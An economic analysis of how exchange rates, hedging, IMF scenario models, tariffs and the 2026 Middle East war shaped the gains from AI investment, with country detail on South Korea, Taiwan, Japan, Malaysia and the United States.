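Hedging helps explain how the dollar could fall while foreigners kept buying. An investor hedges by agreeing to sell dollars later at a price fixed now, which protects against a fall in the dollar. Hedging became expensive after 2022 and many investors had too little protection, according to *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* (2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. When the dollar fell, these investors rushed to hedge, and the resulting sales pushed it down further. A European fund can therefore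 contribute to a fall in the dollar by hedging, even if it keeps all its Nvidia shares.

The dollar then weakened for most of the period from late November 2025 to early March 2026. BIS's *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* describes investors moving money out of large American companies at the end of 2025, amid worries about AI spending. The dollar recovered somewhat when war broke out in the Middle East, because investors still see it as a safe currency.

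The Irish Times' *The mighty dollar is back* (2026) attributes the dollar's later, larger rise to the AI boom and to changed expectations about American interest rates. Interest rates explain more of the pattern. Reuters' *Dollar climbs as renewed AI euphoria fuels Fed hike bets* (2026) reported that the dollar climbed towards a 20-month high in November as Nvidia's shares jumped on the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. But ActionForex's *Dollar Rises as AI Rout Meets Sticky September Fed Hike Bets* (2026) reported that the dollar had also risen in July, while AI shares were falling worldwide. Investors expected the Fed to raise rates on both occasions.

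AI may still have strengthened the dollar indirectly. In November, traders thought the recovery in AI shares gave the Fed more room to raise rates, and Fed officials were already describing AI investment as a source of inflation.

### Countries that sell chips

South Korea makes memory chips for AI data centres, yet the won was weak for the first half of 2026. It fell from 1,467 per dollar in December 2025 (EconoTimes, *South Korean Won Ends at 1,320.2 Per Dollar Near Annual Low*, 2026) to 1,556 on 2 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *South Korean Dollar-Won Rate Closes at 1,324.6, Near 2026 Low*, 2026), then recovered to 1,320 by 8 December.

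Exports probably contributed to the recovery. They reached a record in November, and exporters exchanging their dollars for won helped lift the currency to a 26-month high on 3 December, according to Yonhap's *S. Korean won hits 26-month high against US dollar* (2026). Foreigners were also buying Korean shares that day. The won kept its gains in November while the dollar was rising against the euro and the pound, so general dollar weakness does not explain the recovery well.

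A strong won makes AI cheaper for Korean firms but hurts exporters outside the chip industry. Economists call this problem Dutch disease, after the damage that natural gas exports did to manufacturing in the Netherlands. A car sold for $30,000 brought its Korean maker 46.7 million won at July's exchange rate, but only 39.6 million at December's. If the car costs 43 million won to make, a profit of 3.7 million becomes a loss of 3.4 million. Chip makers also receive fewer won for each dollar, but they can more easily absorb the lower revenue during a boom. A few months of a strong won might not close any car factories, but if it lasted for years, the country would depend more on chips and suffer more when AI investment fell.

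Taiwan also sells AI hardware, but its currency weakened in the autumn of 2026. Focus Taiwan's *Central bank mulls forex intervention after Taiwan dollar losses* (2026) reports that it fell so sharply in October that the central bank promised to intervene if the volatility continued. On 19 October the currency closed at 32.445 per US dollar. It weakened again on 9 and 10 November, although Taiwanese shares rose on both days. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Central Bank Governor Puts Outflows Near $10 Billion Since Nov. 1* (2026) reports Governor Yang Chin-long's estimate that foreign institutions had moved about $10 billion abroad in ten days. Foreign shareholders can take their profits out of Taiwan even while exports bring dollars in.

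### Countries that mainly buy AI

Japanese firms have faced an especially unfavourable exchange rate. The yen reached a 40-year low in July 2026 and was still at 160.73 per dollar on 3 December, even though the Japanese and American governments had intervened several times to support it. The New Zealand dollar fell to a 17-year low in November. Such declines can raise the price of using AI even when AI did little to cause them.

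A falling currency hurts poorer countries more, because it also makes borrowing harder. *Financial channel implications of a weaker dollar for emerging market* (2025), another BIS publication, describes how the weak dollar of 2025 made it easier to raise money in emerging economies. A company that owes dollars but earns pesos can repay its debt more easily when the dollar falls, so lenders are more willing to finance it. When the dollar rises, the company owes more in pesos just as imported chips become more expensive. War makes this combination more likely, because a country's currency tends to weaken when its geopolitical risk rises, according to the IMF.

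Estevão adds that the kind of foreign money a country receives depends on its role in the digital economy. China, India, South Korea and a few others produce and export digital goods and services, and attract relatively stable investment in factories and businesses. Countries that mostly import such technology rely more on foreigners buying their shares and bonds, which can be sold quickly. If Estevão is right, the countries that need foreign currency to pay for AI are also the ones most likely to run short of it. But Taiwan's outflows in November show that countries producing AI hardware can also lose foreign money quickly.

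### Foreign owners of American technology shares

Foreigners who own American technology shares can lose money both on the shares and on the dollar. Their return in their own currency is

(1 + return on the shares) × (1 + change in the dollar) − 1

If shares priced in dollars fall by 20% and the dollar falls by 10%, foreign investors lose 28% in their own currency, compared with 12% if the dollar rises by 10%.

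In the past, the dollar often rose when share prices fell sharply, which gave foreign investors some free protection. The Banque de France shows that this protection had disappeared, for government bonds as well as shares. But the dollar's rise during the fall in AI shares in July 2026 suggests that the protection can return. Investors can't rely on either pattern. If disappointing AI profits caused share prices to fall, the Fed might cut interest rates, which would normally weaken the dollar. A war might instead lead investors to buy dollars.

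Hedging limits the loss. In the first example, an investor who has hedged half of the original holding loses about 23% instead of 28%, before the cost of the hedge. But if many investors hedge only after the dollar starts to fall, they make the fall worse by selling dollars. A fund with $100 million of American shares that raises its hedged share from 50% to 80% has to sell another $30 million.

This matters for AI investment because foreign savings help to pay for it. If foreigners demand a higher return for the currency risk, AI companies' cost of capital rises. The IMF warns that disappointing AI profits could reverse capital flows and spread losses to foreign shareholders. A weaker dollar would partly compensate users abroad by making American AI cheaper for them. For example, a Dutch pension fund might lose billions while Dutch firms paid less for their software.

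### How much currencies matter

Exchange rates mainly change who gets the gains from AI. When the yen falls, a Japanese firm pays more yen for the same AI service, while its American supplier receives the same number of dollars.

The world total can still fall if firms use less AI as a result. Suppose currencies fall by 15% in countries with a quarter of the world's AI use, and firms there keep their AI budgets the same in local currency. They then use 15% less, and world use drops by almost 4%. The economic loss is smaller, because firms give up the least valuable uses first. If computing power is scarce, customers elsewhere will also take up some of what these firms no longer use.

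A rise in the dollar against almost every currency would do more damage. AI would become more expensive for nearly everyone outside the United States, and borrowers with dollar debts would have less money to invest. According to MarketWatch's *U.S. dollar rally faces a major test* (2026), the dollar's rise had not caused a shortage of dollar funding by early December 2026 and had hardly affected share prices.

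For firms that only use AI, falling prices can soon outweigh a weaker currency. If the dollar price of a given level of performance halves every year, the decline cancels the effect of a 15% fall in the currency in about twelve weeks. If the price drops by 90% a year, this takes less than four weeks. Competitors in countries with stable currencies get the same price cuts, though, so the firm remains at a disadvantage. Firms that want the newest models, or that use more AI each year, may also see their total bill keep rising.

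Companies that build data centres get less help from falling prices, because strong demand has kept AI hardware expensive. Prolonged currency weakness is therefore more likely to stop a country from owning AI infrastructure than from using AI.

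## What scenario models and expert forecasts predict

A war or a financial crisis can change interest rates, exchange rates and trade at the same time. To estimate the combined effect, economists use models of the world economy. They start from a forecast, change an assumption such as the oil price or how much firms invest in AI, and calculate how far output moves from the forecast. The IMF has published several such scenarios since October 2025. In them, AI raises or lowers world output by amounts similar to the effects of tariffs, higher interest rates or a long war. The scenarios of October 2025 and April 2026 do not show how much a war or a tariff dispute would change the gains from AI.

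### How the IMF builds its scenarios

The IMF's main forecast combines the work of economists who each follow a particular country. For most AI and tariff scenarios, a separate team uses a model that divides the world into ten regions and assumes that central banks react to inflation. The team builds each scenario by adding changes, called layers, one at a time. A scenario might begin with a fall in AI investment, then add a fall in share prices, then higher borrowing costs.

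The team usually reports a shock's effect on the level of GDP, while economic forecasts usually give GDP's growth rate. If a shock makes GDP 1% lower than expected in 2026, growth that year is about one percentage point lower. If GDP is still 1% lower in 2027, growth that year matches the original forecast. The two measures are therefore comparable only in the first year of a shock.

*Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), the opening chapter of the IMF's April outlook, forecasts average world growth of 3.1% for 2028–31. The forecast includes AI investment but leaves out the direct effects of AI on productivity, because many industries still made little use of the technology. Some gains may have entered indirectly, since the forecast takes account of strong recent productivity growth in the United States, which the IMF expected to fade. The forecast is therefore not evidence that AI will have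 little economic effect.

### When AI does better than expected

The IMF's *A New Global Economic Landscape Slowly Takes Shape* (October 2025) includes a scenario in which AI brings moderately larger benefits than in the outlook's main forecast. Firms invest more in computers and software, especially in the United States and China, and total factor productivity rises by an extra 0.8% over ten years. World GDP is 0.3% higher in 2026 and 1.4% higher in the long run, which the IMF defines as at least 50 years.

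Output rises by more than productivity because firms respond by buying more machines and buildings. If capital receives a third of income, as in the earlier growth example, and firms keep their capital in proportion to output, a 0.8% rise in productivity raises output by 1.2%. Extra AI equipment could explain the rest of the output gain. Over two-fifths of the long-run gain therefore comes from additional capital, which firms can buy only if they can raise the money.

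An extra 0.8% over a decade is at the lower end of the estimates available in 2025. In April 2026, the IMF estimated that faster gains from AI could add up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth in the near term and 0.1 to 0.8 points a year in the medium term. Over ten years, the medium-term gains would make the world economy 1% to 8% larger. Even an extra 0.8 points a year would raise annual growth only from 3.1% to 3.9%, below the 4–5% that Moll and Imas consider reasonable.

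The April outlook also includes a scenario in which American firms invest more because AI is more productive than expected. American investment is 5% above the forecast by 2030 and later settles at 2% above. American GDP is only 0.2% higher in 2026 and 0.5% higher in 2027, because much of the money pays for imports. Output rises by 0.3–0.4% in emerging Asia, which makes much of the equipment, and by 0.3% worldwide.

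This boom hardly changes the economic environment. US inflation rises by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and the Federal Reserve raises its rate by less than a quarter of a point. The dollar falls by about 3% as imports increase.

In October 2026, the IMF modelled another AI boom, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), in the China Securities Journal. In this scenario, companies build more data centres than in the main forecast, and productivity gains are larger and come sooner. By 2029, world GDP is 0.6% higher and China's is 0.7% higher. The world increase is equivalent to about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year over three years.

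### When AI disappoints

In another April scenario, investors conclude that they expected too much from AI. American investment falls by 3–4% in 2026 and 2027, and American GDP is 0.3% lower in the first year and 0.6% lower in the second. World output is 0.2–0.3% lower. Like the gains from the boom, the damage is modest because much of the money American firms spend on servers goes to Asian manufacturers, who bear much of the loss when that spending falls.

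The IMF then adds a financial panic to its scenario. American share prices fall by 20%, about half the fall that followed the dot-com boom, and shares elsewhere fall by 15%. Households that own shares spend less. The extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 0.75 percentage points in the United States and by 0.5 points in other rich countries and China. These changes reduce world output by another 0.6–0.7%. Higher long-term interest rates on government bonds reduce it by a further 0.3%.

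In this scenario, world output in 2026 is 1.2% lower than in the forecast. American GDP is 1.5% lower, the euro area's 1% and China's 0.3%. The fall in AI investment directly causes at most a quarter of the world loss, and financial markets cause the rest. An economy that enters an AI slump with cautious lenders and little debt should therefore suffer less than one in which many investors have borrowed to buy shares.

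The scenario also shows that a collapse in AI investment is weak evidence of how useful the technology is, because investors can be right that AI will be valuable and still pay too much for AI companies. The shocks in this scenario fade over the following years, whereas the productivity gains in the October 2025 scenario build up over ten years and still raise GDP in the long run.

### Wars, tariffs and higher interest rates

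In April 2026, the IMF modelled two scenarios in which the war in the Middle East lasts longer. In the milder one, the adverse scenario described earlier, oil becomes 80% more expensive, then prices fall most of the way back in 2027. World growth is 0.8 percentage points lower in 2026 than the IMF had forecast in January, and 0.2 points lower in 2027. Energy prices cause over half of the loss in 2026, while costlier credit and higher expected inflation cause most of the loss in 2027.

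In the severe scenario, oil costs twice as much as in the January forecast and stays that expensive through 2027. Global growth is 1.3 points lower in 2026 and 1.0 points lower in 2027, when it is only 2.2%. The Federal Reserve prioritizes reducing inflation, so it sets its rate half a point higher than it otherwise would in 2026 and a full point higher in 2027. Emerging markets other than China lose 1.9 points of growth in the first year, almost twice as much as rich countries do.

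Past conflicts suggest that energy accounts for only part of the economic damage. The IMF compared countries' growth with an index of geopolitical risk based on newspaper reports. A year after a large rise in the index (one standard deviation), a country's GDP was about 0.8% lower. Only a tenth of this loss came directly from higher oil prices, while lower consumption and investment accounted for more. A country that produces its own energy may therefore still lose AI investment if a conflict makes companies cautious.

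Tariffs do less damage at first, but their effects can last longer. In one April scenario, the United States, China and the euro area each add 20 percentage points to their tariffs on one another. World output is 0.2% lower in 2026 and 0.7% lower in the long run, because firms build up less capital. American GDP is 0.4% lower in 2026, twice the 0.2% that the AI investment boom adds that year.

A lasting rise in interest rates is even more harmful. In a scenario from October 2025, investors worry about public debt, and the real interest rate on safe loans gradually rises by half a percentage point and stays there. Riskier borrowing also becomes more expensive for several years. World GDP eventually settles about 1.5% lower, enough to cancel the 1.4% long-run gain from AI in the same outlook.

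In the IMF's scenario, however, fear about government debt raises interest rates without raising anyone's productivity, so the comparison is most relevant to countries that pay higher rates but adopt AI late.

| Scenario | World GDP in 2026 | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Larger benefits from AI | +0.3% | +1.4% in the long run |
| Lower tariffs and less uncertainty about trade | about +0.7% | +0.7% in the long run |
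| Fall in AI investment alone | −0.2% to −0.3% | about the same in 2027 |
| Fall in AI investment with a financial panic | −1.2% | fades over several years |
| Tariff war between three large economies | −0.2% | −0.7% in the long run |
| Higher interest rates and costlier credit | −0.6% | −1.5% in the long run |
| Longer war, adverse | −0.8% | about −1.0% by 2027 |
| Longer war, severe | −1.3% | about −2.3% by 2027 |

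The first, second and sixth rows come from the October 2025 outlook and the others from April 2026. The war scenarios use the January 2026 forecast for comparison, so differences of one or two tenths between rows mean little. (The last two figures in the right-hand column add together the losses of growth in 2026 and 2027.)

In the short run, AI's benefits are smaller than most of the other effects. A return to low tariffs adds about twice as much to world output in 2026 as better AI does. AI matters more later if its productivity gains keep accumulating. The April outlook also cites estimates that a breakdown of world trade could reduce GDP by 0.3% to 7% after ten years. This range is about as wide as the IMF's range for AI, so the loss from a trade breakdown and the gain from AI could roughly cancel out, or either could be many times larger than the other.

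### Whether the environment changes what AI adds

The similar sizes in the table do not prove that a poor environment limits AI. A war could reduce growth by 1.3 points while AI still adds 0.3 points, the same as in peacetime.

To find out whether a tariff war changes what AI adds, an economist has to run the model four times: with neither change, with AI alone, with tariffs alone, and with both. The effect of tariffs on AI's contribution is then

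(output with both − output with tariffs alone) − (output with AI alone − output with neither)

If the result is zero, AI adds the same amount with or without the tariffs. If it is negative, the tariffs reduce AI's contribution.

The IMF's April scenario starts with the AI boom, then adds changes in China and Europe, and finally tariffs. It does not include an estimate of the tariffs' effect without the AI boom. Suppose AI alone would raise output by 0.3%, tariffs alone would lower it by 0.2%, and both together would leave it unchanged. AI would then add only 0.2% in a world with tariffs. But adding AI first and tariffs second would give +0.3% for AI and −0.3% for tariffs, which counts the lost AI benefit as tariff damage. The published effects add up to the total whether or not the changes affect each other, so their sum cannot show whether tariffs reduce AI's benefits.

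The model can still capture some effects of economic and geopolitical conditions on AI. For example, a tariff makes imported equipment more expensive, and higher interest rates discourage firms from buying it. But in the October 2025 scenario, the IMF's economists set the productivity gain themselves, so a war or tariff reduces it only if they enter a lower figure.

The IMF's October 2025 scenario gives larger productivity gains to economies whose work is easier to automate and which are better prepared to adopt AI. These differences mostly reflect lasting features such as digital infrastructure and skills. The scenario does not lower a country's preparedness when its currency collapses or its energy supply fails.

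In its written analysis, the IMF said in April that broad gains from AI depended on more electricity and a larger supply of other critical inputs. By October it was warning that energy shortages could weaken the growth AI had brought, as Hou (2026) reports in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, an article for the Chinese financial news service Yicai. This limit on AI is plausible, but without an estimate of its size it is hard to say whether it would reduce the gains by a tenth or eliminate most of them.

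In the short run, losing part of AI's contribution would make little difference to world growth. If a severe war halved the 0.3% that AI adds in its first year, the loss would be 0.15%, compared with 1.3% from the war itself. A lasting obstacle that halved the long-run gain of 1.4% would cost 0.7% of world GDP every year, as much as the tariff war in the IMF's scenario. Models that cover only a few years can therefore leave out most of the cost.

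The World Economic Forum describes four possible futures in a grid that combines geopolitics with technology adoption. The grid has the same structure as the four model runs, but it can show the size of the effect only if each future comes with a comparable growth figure.

### The same AI with slow and fast adoption

Barhoumi and colleagues describe an exercise that kept the technology the same across scenarios and changed the conditions around it. In December 2025, the IMF and the University of Virginia brought together about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts, who assumed that by the early 2030s AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and physical work. In one scenario, regulation, public resistance, weak infrastructure and a lack of skills make adoption slow and uneven. In the other, called runaway diffusion, firms adopt AI quickly almost everywhere.

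Six groups of seven or eight experts first discussed what would happen over five years if governments kept their existing policies. They then considered how governments might respond. They expected AI to raise productivity and output in both scenarios, but more with fast adoption. With slow adoption, they expected lightly regulated industries to move ahead while others fell behind. They did not estimate growth in either scenario, so the exercise supports the view that conditions matter but does not show how much.

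The conditions that differed were also mainly institutional, so the exercise is more informative about regulation and skills than about weak macroeconomic conditions. Infrastructure overlaps most clearly with macroeconomics and geopolitics, since high interest rates or a war can delay a power station.

The participants expected parts of the economy to weaken even with fast adoption. Many people would lose their jobs, which would reduce consumer spending and leave some households unable to repay their loans. Banks could then suffer losses and lend less. Governments would collect less tax on wages just as more people needed support. AI could therefore cause some of the economic weakness that people usually treat as an external limit on its effects.

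In this forecast, the economic environment also influences where the gains go. When adoption is fast, companies move more easily to countries with reliable energy, clear rules and low taxes. Countries without these advantages lose investment and adopt AI more slowly. Manufacturing moves back to rich countries as robots reduce the importance of cheap labour. Gains would be redirected in this way even if the world as a whole benefited greatly.

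The exercise helps identify possible consequences that a standard model leaves out, but it is weak evidence of how likely they are. The organisers chose the participants, most of whom worked for one institution, and asked them for challenging scenarios. The published account reports the groups' general conclusions but not how many people disagreed.

### How the war scenarios compare with 2026

In October the IMF expected oil to be almost as expensive as in its adverse scenario from April, but it expected the world economy to do much better. In the scenario, oil averaged about $100 a barrel in 2026, world growth was 2.5% and inflation was 5.4%. The October forecast was for an average oil price of about $96, growth of 3.1% and inflation of 4.7%.

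Producers and consumers adapted to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which limited the damage to world growth. The IMF estimated that the closure would have cut growth by 0.9 percentage points in 2026 without any response, according to Xinhua, but the net loss was about 0.3 points. Gulf producers sent oil by other routes, other countries produced more, and companies drew on their stocks. The world economy also needs less oil per unit of output than it used to. Some of this protection is temporary, because stocks eventually run out.

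Financial markets also remained calmer than in the scenario. Hou reports that the IMF attributes this partly to the technology boom. If so, optimism about AI helped the world economy in a way the April war scenarios left out, by keeping investors lending and buying shares during a war that might otherwise have frightened them. Investment in data centres also added to demand.

Treating the war and AI as independent is therefore misleading. Optimism about AI can soften a geopolitical shock while it lasts, but if it ends during a war, the world faces both problems at once. Subtracting the 1.2% loss in the AI disappointment scenario from the 2.0% growth in the severe war scenario would leave growth of 0.8% in 2026. This estimate probably overstates the loss because it counts some of the rise in companies' borrowing costs twice, but it also leaves out the chance that lenders who have already lost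 money on AI react more strongly to a war.

According to Kurtenbach, the IMF's main forecast in October 2026 expects demand for AI to grow more moderately and oil and gas shipments through the strait to resume by March 2027. Growth could be higher than forecast if the AI boom lasts longer, or lower if the strait stays closed past that date.

### What forecasts can and cannot show

The IMF's growth forecast for 2026 also shows that a forecast can be right for the wrong reasons. In October 2025 the IMF expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, and it gave the same figure a year later. But its 2025 forecast assumed, based on futures prices, that oil would cost about $66 a barrel in 2026, and oil turned out to be about 45% more expensive. Unexpected good news, including strong AI investment, offset the damage from the war.

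Forecasts for single countries were much less accurate. The IMF had expected Saudi Arabia to grow by 4.0% in 2026 and now expects its economy to shrink by 3.3%. When Patterson and Thakker wrote, forecasters predicted growth of 1.7% for the United States, which is 0.6 points below the IMF's latest figure. That gap is twice the 0.3 points that the IMF thinks faster gains from AI might add to world growth in the near term. We therefore cannot tell which AI scenario is correct from one or two years of growth figures.

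Probability estimates have a similar weakness. In April 2026 the IMF estimated a 25% chance that world growth would be below 2% that year, and about a 35% chance of at least a mild American recession. Its economists calculate such figures by repeatedly drawing shocks from past data, giving extra weight to bad years, including those of the 1970s oil crises. This method is reasonable for wars and recessions, which have happened many times, but it cannot give a meaningful probability for AI that replaces most human work, because no past year contains anything similar.

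Forecasters who focus on AI, such as Metaculus users, often predict when it will reach a certain level of ability. Some people in the technology industry already consider eight to ten years a conservative estimate for general AI, according to Barhoumi and colleagues. Economic growth is hard to predict from these dates alone, because two people who agree that general AI will arrive in 2032 can still disagree about how quickly firms will use it or whether electricity will run short.

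A conditional forecast separates these disagreements. The forecaster says how fast the economy would grow if AI progressed quickly, and how fast it would grow otherwise. The overall forecast is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

expected growth = probability of fast progress × growth with fast progress + probability of slower progress × growth with slower progress

Suppose two economists both forecast overall growth of 2.5%, and both expect 2% if AI progresses slowly. The first gives fast progress a 25% chance and expects it to bring growth of 4%. The second gives it a 10% chance but expects growth of 7%. News of a major advance in AI would lead the second to raise their overall forecast much more than the first would. A survey that reports only the average or the median would hide this difference.

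Even a good conditional forecast does not isolate the effect of AI. If AI progresses fastest when credit is cheap and chips move freely across borders, then a forecast of growth with fast progress also includes the benefits of cheap credit and open trade. Attributing all the additional growth to AI would overestimate its effect and underestimate the effect of these conditions. It would be more useful to ask the same forecasters to predict growth under equally fast AI progress, first with low interest rates and then with high ones. The difference would show how much they expect costly credit to matter once AI is powerful, though they could all be wrong about a technology that nobody has yet seen transform an economy.

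## What economic growth in 2025 and 2026 shows

Two large shocks hit the world economy while companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. The United States sharply raised its tariffs in 2025, and a war in the Middle East cut off much of the Gulf's oil and gas starting in late February 2026. Because AI caused neither shock, economists can treat them as a partial natural experiment and compare the countries they affected more with those they affected less.

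### From the tariffs to the war

In its October 2025 forecast, the IMF put the average US tariff at 18.7%. This average weights each tariff by US imports before the increases, so it does not fall when importers switch to suppliers that face lower tariffs. The world economy still grew by 3.5% in 2025.

Other countries' tariffs on American goods averaged only 3.5%. American firms bought less from China and more from Taiwan, Vietnam and, to a lesser extent, Mexico, while Chinese firms sold more to the rest of Asia. American importers and consumers paid most of the US tariffs. The US government exempted many computers and chips in April 2025, so growth that year is weak evidence of what a tariff on AI equipment would do.

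On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz. A fifth of the world's crude oil and natural gas passes through the strait, according to CP24's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year* (2026). Court rulings and government decisions had reduced the average American tariff to 13.5% by April. Trade policy was becoming less harmful just as energy became more expensive, so a comparison of growth in 2025 and 2026 includes the effects of both changes.

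Before the war, the IMF would have forecast world growth of 3.4% for 2026. In April it forecast 3.1%, assuming that the fighting would end within weeks and that oil would average $82 a barrel. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) lowered the forecast to 3.0% in July. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) raised it back to 3.1% in October, although the IMF then assumed an oil price of $95.74 a barrel, about 17% higher than it had assumed in April.

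### What made up for the lost oil

The IMF estimated in October that the closure lowered growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the loss would have been about 0.6 points larger without other oil supplies and the world's lower need for oil. Subtracting the 0.3-point loss from the pre-war forecast of 3.4% gives the IMF's current forecast of 3.1%, which leaves no difference to attribute to AI.

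AI may still have helped keep the slowdown mild. The pre-war forecast already included a lot of AI investment, and later good news about AI may have offset other bad news, such as higher borrowing costs. But the IMF's April outlook also lists reasons that have little to do with AI, including lower tariffs, government support and a strong end to 2025.

A rough calculation also suggests that AI's direct contribution to world growth is modest. South Korea and Taiwan, the main exporters of AI hardware, produce between 2% and 3% of world output. Even if all their growth in 2026 came from AI, it would add only about 0.15 percentage points to world growth. The United States produces about 15% of world output, and Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Even if that whole increase had come in one year, it would have added less than 0.05 percentage points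 to world growth.

The total of about 0.2 points is a third of the growth that the energy market saved. It leaves out China, the smaller exporters and the effect of rising share prices, so the true figure could be higher. But losing even 0.2 points would lower world growth to 2.9%, so the IMF can be right that AI investment kept growth above 3%, although AI offset only a small part of the potential damage from the war.

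According to Xinhua, the IMF warns that oil stocks are falling towards levels at which prices could jump. More AI investment would not replace the missing oil, and data centres would increase energy demand.

### Energy importers and hardware exporters

In October the IMF attributed the differences between countries mainly to their exposure to the energy shock and their place in the AI hardware supply chain.

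| Economy | Energy | Role in AI hardware | Growth forecast for 2026 | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | imports almost all its oil and gas | major exporter | 3.3% | +1.4 points since April |
| Malaysia | exports gas | exporter | 5.1% | +0.7 points |
| Thailand | imports much of its energy | exporter | 2.0% | +0.7 points |
| United States | net exporter | major buyer | 2.3% | none since April |
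| Euro area | imports most of its energy | mostly a buyer | 1.1% | none since April |
| Britain | net importer | mostly a buyer | 1.3% | +0.5 points since April |
| Saudi Arabia | exporter whose main route is closed | mostly a buyer | −3.3% | −5.0 points since July |

The figures for Malaysia and Thailand come from the World Bank, and the others come from the IMF. The IMF raised South Korea's forecast twice, by 0.7 points each time. The first increase, in July, was the largest upward revision among 30 major economies, according to Jun's *IMF lifts Korea's growth outlook to 2.6%* (2026). The second, in November, brought the forecast to 3.9%, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises Korea's 2026 growth forecast to 3.9% on chip boom* (2026).

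South Korea's growth forecast rose twice as much as Malaysia's, even though South Korea imports nearly all its fuel and should be hurt more by expensive energy. Taiwan, which also imports nearly all its fuel, is forecast to grow by 10.7%, after roughly 8.8% in 2025. *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향* (Kim, 2026), an article on the Korean news site inews24, reports these figures. Costly energy may still have harmed South Korea and Taiwan, because they sell far more AI hardware than Malaysia does and those sales could have outweighed the harm. But the figures show that a country can earn a great deal from AI during a severe energy shock, at least while it can still buy fuel at a higher price and keep its chip factories supplied with electricity.

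Malaysia's economy grew by 5.4% in the first quarter of 2026 and 6% in the second. Most of the unexpected growth came from foreign demand for electronics and computer services, according to Xinhua's *World Bank lifts Malaysia's 2026 growth forecast to 5.1 pct* (2026), although the World Bank expects domestic demand to remain the main source of growth. The Star's *Malaysia on track to exceed 2026 GDP growth forecast* (2026) reports growth of 5.5% over the first nine months, which implies that growth slowed to about 5% in the third quarter.

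Thailand shows that exporting AI hardware does not guarantee fast growth. Its growth forecast rose as much as Malaysia's, but from only 1.3%. The Bank of Thailand expects 2.4% growth, slightly more than the World Bank does, but considers the recovery too concentrated, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Raises Growth Forecasts but Warns Recovery Remains Concentrated* (2026). Lawder lists Mexico as another hardware supplier whose forecast the IMF raised.

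Poor countries that import energy and sell no AI hardware have fared worst. In April, when the IMF still expected a short war, it lowered its forecast for their combined growth in 2026 and 2027 by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for rich energy importers. Growth in emerging and developing economies as a whole will slow from 4.5% in 2025 to 3.7% in 2026, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). But much of that slowdown comes from the war zone and its neighbours, where the IMF expects the economies of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 10%.

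Britain and India do not fit the pattern. Britain imports energy and exports little AI hardware, but the IMF raised its growth forecast for the country. India imports most of its oil but should still grow by 7%, which Hou attributes to strong demand at home and a strong service sector. Energy trade and AI hardware exports alone cannot explain every country's growth, and they explain it best in extreme cases such as Taiwan and the Gulf.

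Just 32 countries produce 95% of world growth, partly because a few large countries are growing, with or without AI. China, with about a fifth of world output, contributes roughly 0.9 of the 3.1 percentage points of growth. India contributes about 0.6 points, twice as much as the United States. The shrinking Gulf economies also reduce the world total, so fewer growing countries are needed to reach 95% of it.

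### How much AI added to American growth

Estimates of AI's effect on American growth differ mainly in how they treat imports. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending and subtracting whatever came from abroad:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys an imported server for $100, investment and imports both rise by $100, and GDP stays the same. If the company also pays American builders $30 to house the server, GDP rises by $30. An economist who looked only at investment would report that the project added $130 to GDP.

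Economists calculate a category's contribution to growth by multiplying its share of GDP by its growth rate. For example, if AI investment is 2% of GDP and grows by 40% in a year, it appears to add 0.8 percentage points to growth. If imported AI equipment is 1.5% of GDP and also grows by 40%, it subtracts 0.6 points, which leaves a net contribution of 0.2 points.

Furman's figures for data centres have almost the same proportions as the server example. If the extra spending, 1.3% of GDP, had built up evenly over three years, it would seem to explain almost a fifth of annual growth of 2.3%. After subtracting imports, that share would fall to about a twentieth.

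In the last quarter of 2025, American companies continued to increase their spending on technology, but the IMF found that imports offset the effect of this spending on GDP. The economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.5%, because a government shutdown had temporarily cut public spending.

The net figure better indicates what the United States would lose if AI investment stopped, because most of the imports would stop too. It still includes the profits of American chip designers, because when Nvidia sells a chip made in Taiwan to an American buyer for more than its import value, the difference adds to American GDP. It leaves out the effect of share prices on consumption.

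For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out, because one country's import is another's export. The American economy is roughly ten times as large as the South Korean and Taiwanese economies combined, so imports worth 1% of American GDP are worth about 10% of their combined GDP. Not all the equipment comes from these two countries, and part of its price pays for components from elsewhere. Even so, spending that adds little to American growth can have a large effect on a smaller exporter's economy.

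### What the chip boom did for South Korea

South Korea's growth should rise from 1.1% in 2025 to between 3% and 4% in 2026. Its current account surplus grows much more, from 6.5% to 18.8% of GDP, according to Kim. Higher memory chip prices probably explain much of the difference. If a company sells the same number of chips at twice the price, its export revenue doubles, but real GDP stays the same because statisticians value output at constant prices. Growth figures therefore understate how much money South Korea has made from AI. The same price increases make data centres more expensive and, as Hou reports, have begun to raise the prices of other goods in rich countries.

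Jun (2026), in *IMF raises Korea's growth forecast to 3.3%*, reports that most Korean households had felt little of the recovery by October. A month later, the IMF still saw growth spreading only slowly beyond the technology sector. Record chip exports had raised company profits and tax revenue, which gave the government more money to help people who gained nothing from the boom.

The boom could also make credit more expensive for them. Kim explains that in a country that imports energy and sells technology, costly fuel and strong demand both push up prices. The IMF concludes that such countries have a stronger case for high interest rates. A Korean shopkeeper with a loan may therefore face weak economic conditions partly because chip makers are doing so well.

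A few buyers and sellers dominate trade in AI computing hardware. South Korea and Taiwan account for 62% of net trade, and the United States and China for more than three-quarters of net import demand. A handful of American companies can therefore quickly affect both exporters by changing their plans. On 13 October, the day the IMF raised South Korea's growth forecast to 3.3%, South Korean shares closed 5.5% lower as investors across Asia sold AI stocks. The IMF expects Taiwan's growth to slow to 4.3% in 2027 even without a collapse in demand.

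### The usual cost of geopolitical risk

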